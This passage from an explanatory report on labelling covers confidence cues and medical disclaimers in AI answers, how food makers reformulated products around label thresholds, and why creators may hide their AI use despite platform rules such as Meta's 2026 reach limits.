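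Highlighting may work better for facts than for the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment. They cite earlier research in which highlighting made people less likely to rely on wrong answers when searching for information. A doubtful date or name is often a single word, so a highlight can mark it directly, whereas a faulty argument can consist entirely of words to which the model assigned a high probability.

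A mark for the whole answer avoids this problem, and results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers can use three levels. But Steyvers and colleagues tested sentences within the explanation, not coloured symbols or bars beside it. A symbol would be quicker to read and could follow the same format on every answer, but it would be easier to ignore after the first few hundred answers.

### Medical disclaimers and the cost of a mistake

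Models have almost stopped adding disclaimers to medical answers. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

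How much users lost depends on which answers used to have disclaimers. They lost a useful signal if models had added disclaimers mainly to dangerous or doubtful answers, but only a general reminder and little information about risk if models had added them more or less at random. We can't tell which from the overall percentages. A disclaimer on 1% of answers could be more informative than one on 26% if the model kept it for the most dangerous or doubtful 1%.

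The study recommends including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the severity of the case and the kind of question. If every medical answer has a disclaimer, its presence shows users only that the subject is medical, as a fixed notice would. The disclaimer must be adapted to the case to show someone with chest pain that their situation is more urgent than a mild cold.

Like a label on a post, a chatbot warning such as "high risk" doesn't show whether it grades the chance of an error or the harm an error could do. Suppose a chatbot's answers about the dose of a strong medicine are wrong 2% of the time, and its answers about old films are wrong 30% of the time. A scale based on the chance of error would put the stronger warning on the film answers, while a scale based on harm would put it on the medicine answers, because even a rare mistake about a dose could kill someone.

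A model can avoid this ambiguity because it can write a sentence instead of choosing a grade. For the medicine, it could write, "I'm fairly sure of this dose, but a mistake could be dangerous, so check it with a pharmacist." That tells the user how confident the model is, what harm is possible and what the user can do. For the question about tap water, it could write that boiling kills germs but doesn't remove lead, and that the water company can confirm which is the problem. Both warnings depend on the model correctly identifying when a mistake would matter.

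## How do labels change what producers make and disclose?

Food makers have changed recipes to get a better label or avoid a bad one, often by just enough to cross a threshold. Creators who use AI can usually get a better label with less effort, by declaring less AI than they used or by declaring nothing. They lose some trust and engagement when they disclose AI use, and platforms miss much of what they hide. In December 2026 Meta began to limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators do not disclose, but it is too early to know whether this works.

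### What food makers changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 studies of food labels, a few of which measured how manufacturers responded. Labelling reduced the sodium in products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%. The sodium estimate is based on four results and is compatible with a reduction of between 0.6% and 17.3%. The trans fat estimate is based on three results.

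*Front and center* (Tufts Now, 2018) reports that the researchers found no significant change in calories, saturated fat, sugar or fibre, although few studies had looked for one. The senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, notes that sodium and trans fat are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than naturally occurring fat or calories.

Shangguan and colleagues found no clear difference between types of label, but a later review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, did. Nearly all the studies of labels that interpret the nutrition numbers, such as traffic lights, found that manufacturers had changed their recipes. Neither of the two studies of labels that only state the numbers found this. That is only two studies, but the result makes sense because manufacturers have less to fear from a number that shoppers can't easily judge.

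### Why a threshold rewards small changes

Chile introduced its octagonal "high in" labels after the studies in that meta-analysis. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, examined 94 breakfast cereals there. In 2016, 55 were over the first calorie limit of 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. By 2018, 13 of these no longer exceeded it, and eight of them were right at the limit. Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit of 22.5 grams, nine fell below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams.

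Manufacturers had good reason to stop there. Sales of cereals with octagons fell by about a quarter relative to those without, but once a cereal avoided the octagon, cutting more sugar did not improve its label. The table shows how three cereals would fare under Chile's first sugar limit and under an invented scale with a new grade every 5 grams.

| Change in sugar per 100 g | Chile's first limit | Scale with a grade every 5 g |
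|---|---|---|
| From 24 g to 22 g | Loses its octagon | Same grade |
| From 38 g to 28 g | Keeps its octagon | Two grades better |
| From 19 g to 9 g | Never had an octagon | Two grades better |

The threshold rewards only the smallest of the three cuts, while the scale rewards the two large ones. A graded scale also has thresholds, but they are spread along its length, so most products can reach one.

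*Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* found that most early changes across Chile's food groups were close to the limits. The share of milk drinks over the sugar limit fell from 32% to 2%, while the share of desserts and ice creams with any octagon only fell from 43% to 42%. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) found that clustering at the limits varied greatly between food types, which they think reflects the cost of changing each recipe.

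Manufacturers in Chile kept reformulating their products as the country twice tightened its nutrient limits for warning labels. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) applied the final, strictest limits to best-selling products from every year. The share exceeding at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 63.4% in 2017 and 52.5% in 2020. By 2020, most kinds of sweet food had less sugar across the whole range of products, not only in those near the limit. The study had no comparison country, and the law also restricted advertising and school sales, which gave manufacturers other reasons to change.

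Bauner and Rahman (2023), in *The Effect of Front-Of-Package Nutrition Labelling on Product Composition*, looked for the same behaviour under a graded label. They calculated Nutri-Scores for 5,835 new cereals, popcorns and potato snacks in France, Italy and Britain. After France adopted the label, the scores of its new products improved relative to those in the other two countries, by 1.0 point for cereals, 3.2 for popcorn and 0.4 for potato snacks.

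Some manufacturers also aimed to just reach a grade. The share of products that only just earned their letter rose by 7.4 percentage points for popcorn and 3.1 for cereals, but did not rise for potato snacks. To check whether chance explained the increases, Bauner and Rahman repeated the analysis 1,000 times with boundaries in random places. The real boundaries produced a larger increase than 95% of the random ones for popcorn but only 84% for cereals, so the evidence for cereals is weak.

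The original Nutri-Score gave a C to any food scoring between 3 and 10, so a manufacturer could worsen a recipe from 3 to 10 and keep the same grade. Bauner and Rahman suggest that narrower grades would be harder to exploit, though shoppers might find them harder to use.

An AI scheme with a numerical boundary would encourage the same tactics. If the "mostly AI" label applied once AI had written half the words, an editor could reword a few sentences of an article at 52% and label it "mixed". The rewording would not make the article more reliable, whereas cutting a cereal's sugar from 24 to 22 grams does make it slightly healthier.

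### Leaving the label off

Producers can also abandon a voluntary label when it no longer makes their products look good. Stricter Nutri-Score rules took effect in Germany in January 2026. The consumer group Foodwatch then identified 33 manufacturers that had withdrawn the label from some or all of their products (Yates (2026), in *Major food groups drop Nutri-Score labels in Germany*). Danone, for example, removed the label from its Actimel drink, which would have dropped from a B to an E, but kept it on other brands.

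If all shoppers treated a missing Nutri-Score as a bad sign, a manufacturer with a D would have reason to show it, because leaving it off would suggest an E. AI labels give creators less reason to disclose, because people who see labels on some posts tend to trust unlabelled ones slightly more. A creator who doesn't disclose AI use may therefore avoid the drawbacks of a label and also gain a little trust.

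### What it costs to disclose AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less (University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). These percentages are not Cohen's d, so we can't compare them directly with most of the effects in earlier sections.

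The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann found it whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law that makes everyone disclose may not remove the loss. They attribute it to a feeling that work done with AI is less legitimate, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking.

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) used 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts to study TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy, according to Science Says. Posts with an AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, and about 7% less engagement overall (Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*).

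Creators decide which posts to make with AI, so labelled posts may differ from others in ways no comparison can fully account for. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight experiments, in which disclosure again reduced engagement. People felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. The drop was smaller when the disclosure pointed to greater effort.

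A small experiment could easily miss a drop of 7%, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the experiments that found no change in intentions to like or share.

Labelling a post as only partly AI-made still reduces engagement. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School found that people engaged less with posts labelled either "AI-generated" or "AI-enhanced" than with human-made posts (Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*). The effect was strongest for emotional content, so a label might reduce engagement with a charity appeal or a personal story more than with a product demonstration.

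A detailed disclosure can reduce trust more than a brief one, as it did in the small news experiment by Prajod and colleagues. Both kinds of notice led readers to check the article's sources more often, and the detailed notice had the larger effect. Checking sources is useful to readers, but a publisher who looks only at trust would choose the one-line notice.

Creators seem to expect these reactions. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator who makes finance posts for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The creator had not disclosed this because it seemed a minor adjustment, and worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Another recalled a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation. These are only two people's accounts, but tiers could solve the problem they describe. If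 a label clearly meant "AI extended the background", honest creators would have less to fear from using it.

### When creators choose their own tier

Tiers also give creators a new way to understate AI use. Judging by Merle, Schneider and Krueger's experiment, a publisher could gain about half a point of credibility, on a seven-point scale, by labelling an entirely AI-written story "AI-assisted" instead of "AI-generated".

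Food makers can't misstate a product's contents as easily as creators can misstate their use of AI, because anyone can have a laboratory independently measure the sugar in a box of cereal. A finished article contains no comparable record of who wrote each sentence, and even its authors may disagree about how to count AI's share. Detection software is also worse at identifying partly edited images than fully generated ones, so a platform would struggle to prove that a creator had chosen the wrong tier.

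Understating AI use is also easier to excuse than not declaring it, because a creator who declared "AI-assisted" can argue about what "assisted" means. The middle tier would therefore probably attract creators who belong in the top one. If readers noticed, they would begin to distrust everyone in that tier, including those who had used AI only to fix their grammar.

### When does hiding pay?

A creator who cares only about engagement can compare the certain cost of disclosing with the possible cost of getting caught:

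expected cost of hiding = chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose a post would get 10,000 likes without a label, and a label reduces that by 7%. A producer who discloses AI use would then lose 700 likes. The table shows the expected loss from hiding AI use at three detection rates. Two of these rates come from Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, in which platforms labelled 33% of deepfakes on risky topics and 61% of test uploads.

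| Chance of detection | Expected cost if detection loses 1,000 likes | Expected cost if detection loses 5,000 likes | Loss needed to make disclosing cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 500 | More than 7,000 |
| 33% | 330 | 1,650 | More than about 2,120 |
| 61% | 610 | 3,050 | More than about 1,150 |

If a producer who is caught loses 1,000 likes, hiding AI use loses fewer likes on average than disclosing it at all three detection rates. If being caught loses them 5,000, disclosing loses fewer at the two higher rates but not at 10%. The 10% rate may be the most realistic for someone who removes the metadata before uploading. The 33% figure could also overstate the chance of catching a dishonest uploader, because some of the labeled deepfakes in the audit may have come from honest ones.

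Detecting posts quickly matters as much as detecting a large share of them. A post that has already collected 9,000 of the 10,000 likes it would eventually get can lose at most 1,000 when the platform limits its reach.

Hiding AI use can also damage a producer's reputation. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, and they suggest that a strictly enforced policy could persuade people to disclose. But if one in three cases is detected, exposure would have to reduce trust by more than three times as much as disclosure does before disclosing became the better choice. If disclosure reduces trust by 18%, exposure would have to reduce it by more than 54%.

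Honest creators lose a few likes by disclosing, but the maker of the fake video of the mayor would lose the ability to deceive viewers. If the platform catches the unlabeled video and limits its reach, the maker is no worse off than if they had labeled it, so hiding the use of AI remains the better choice at almost any detection rate. The penalty can still reduce the number of people who see the video, but only if the platform finds it quickly.

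### Meta's limits on reach

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI-generated content that creators had not disclosed. The rule covers photorealistic images and video and realistic audio that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). It does not cover minor AI edits or obviously stylised material such as cartoons. Until then, Meta had required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images, and its help page listed only that there "may be penalties". The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

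When Meta detects a post with undisclosed AI use, it notifies the creator that the post's reach is limited. The creator can make the post eligible for recommendations again by adding the label, or ask for a review if the detection was wrong. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose face restrictions on their entire profile or Page (Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Instagram also warns some people before they publish if their file contains signs of AI use.

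Meta has tried to encourage creators to disclose AI use by giving them more to lose by hiding it and by promising that a label will not in itself reduce a post's visibility on Instagram. But viewers may like a labelled post less, and if Instagram's recommendations favour posts with more likes, the post could still lose some reach.

Because creators can add a label later, a first offence carries little penalty. A creator could post without a label, wait to see whether Meta notices, and disclose only if it does. The penalty would then be the recommendations lost in the meantime. The rule for repeat offenders is therefore probably more important, at least for creators who depend on a single account. It would matter much less to someone who opens an account for one deception and then abandons it.

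The rule penalises people for failing to label content, not for the harm it causes. If the maker of the mayor's video added a label, the video would remain eligible for recommendations under this rule, although Meta's misinformation policies might still apply. The rule could also encourage too many labels. A photographer who isn't sure whether an edit counts as minor risks losing recommendations by not disclosing it but, according to Instagram, loses none by disclosing it. If many people reason this way, the label will appear on more ordinary photographs and become less informative to viewers.

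Nobody yet knows how many more creators will disclose, or how many honest ones will lose reach by mistake. Instagram expects more labels but admits that its systems will make errors. Hutchinson warns in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) that wider enforcement could bring more false positives. Harrison Dupré doubts in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, because the company has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse.

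Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many posts had AI labels that users saw or clicked on. A rise in those totals wouldn't necessarily mean that creators had become more honest, because detection could have improved or people could be posting more AI content. The share of realistic AI posts that carry a label would be a better measure, but calculating it requires finding the unlabelled ones too.
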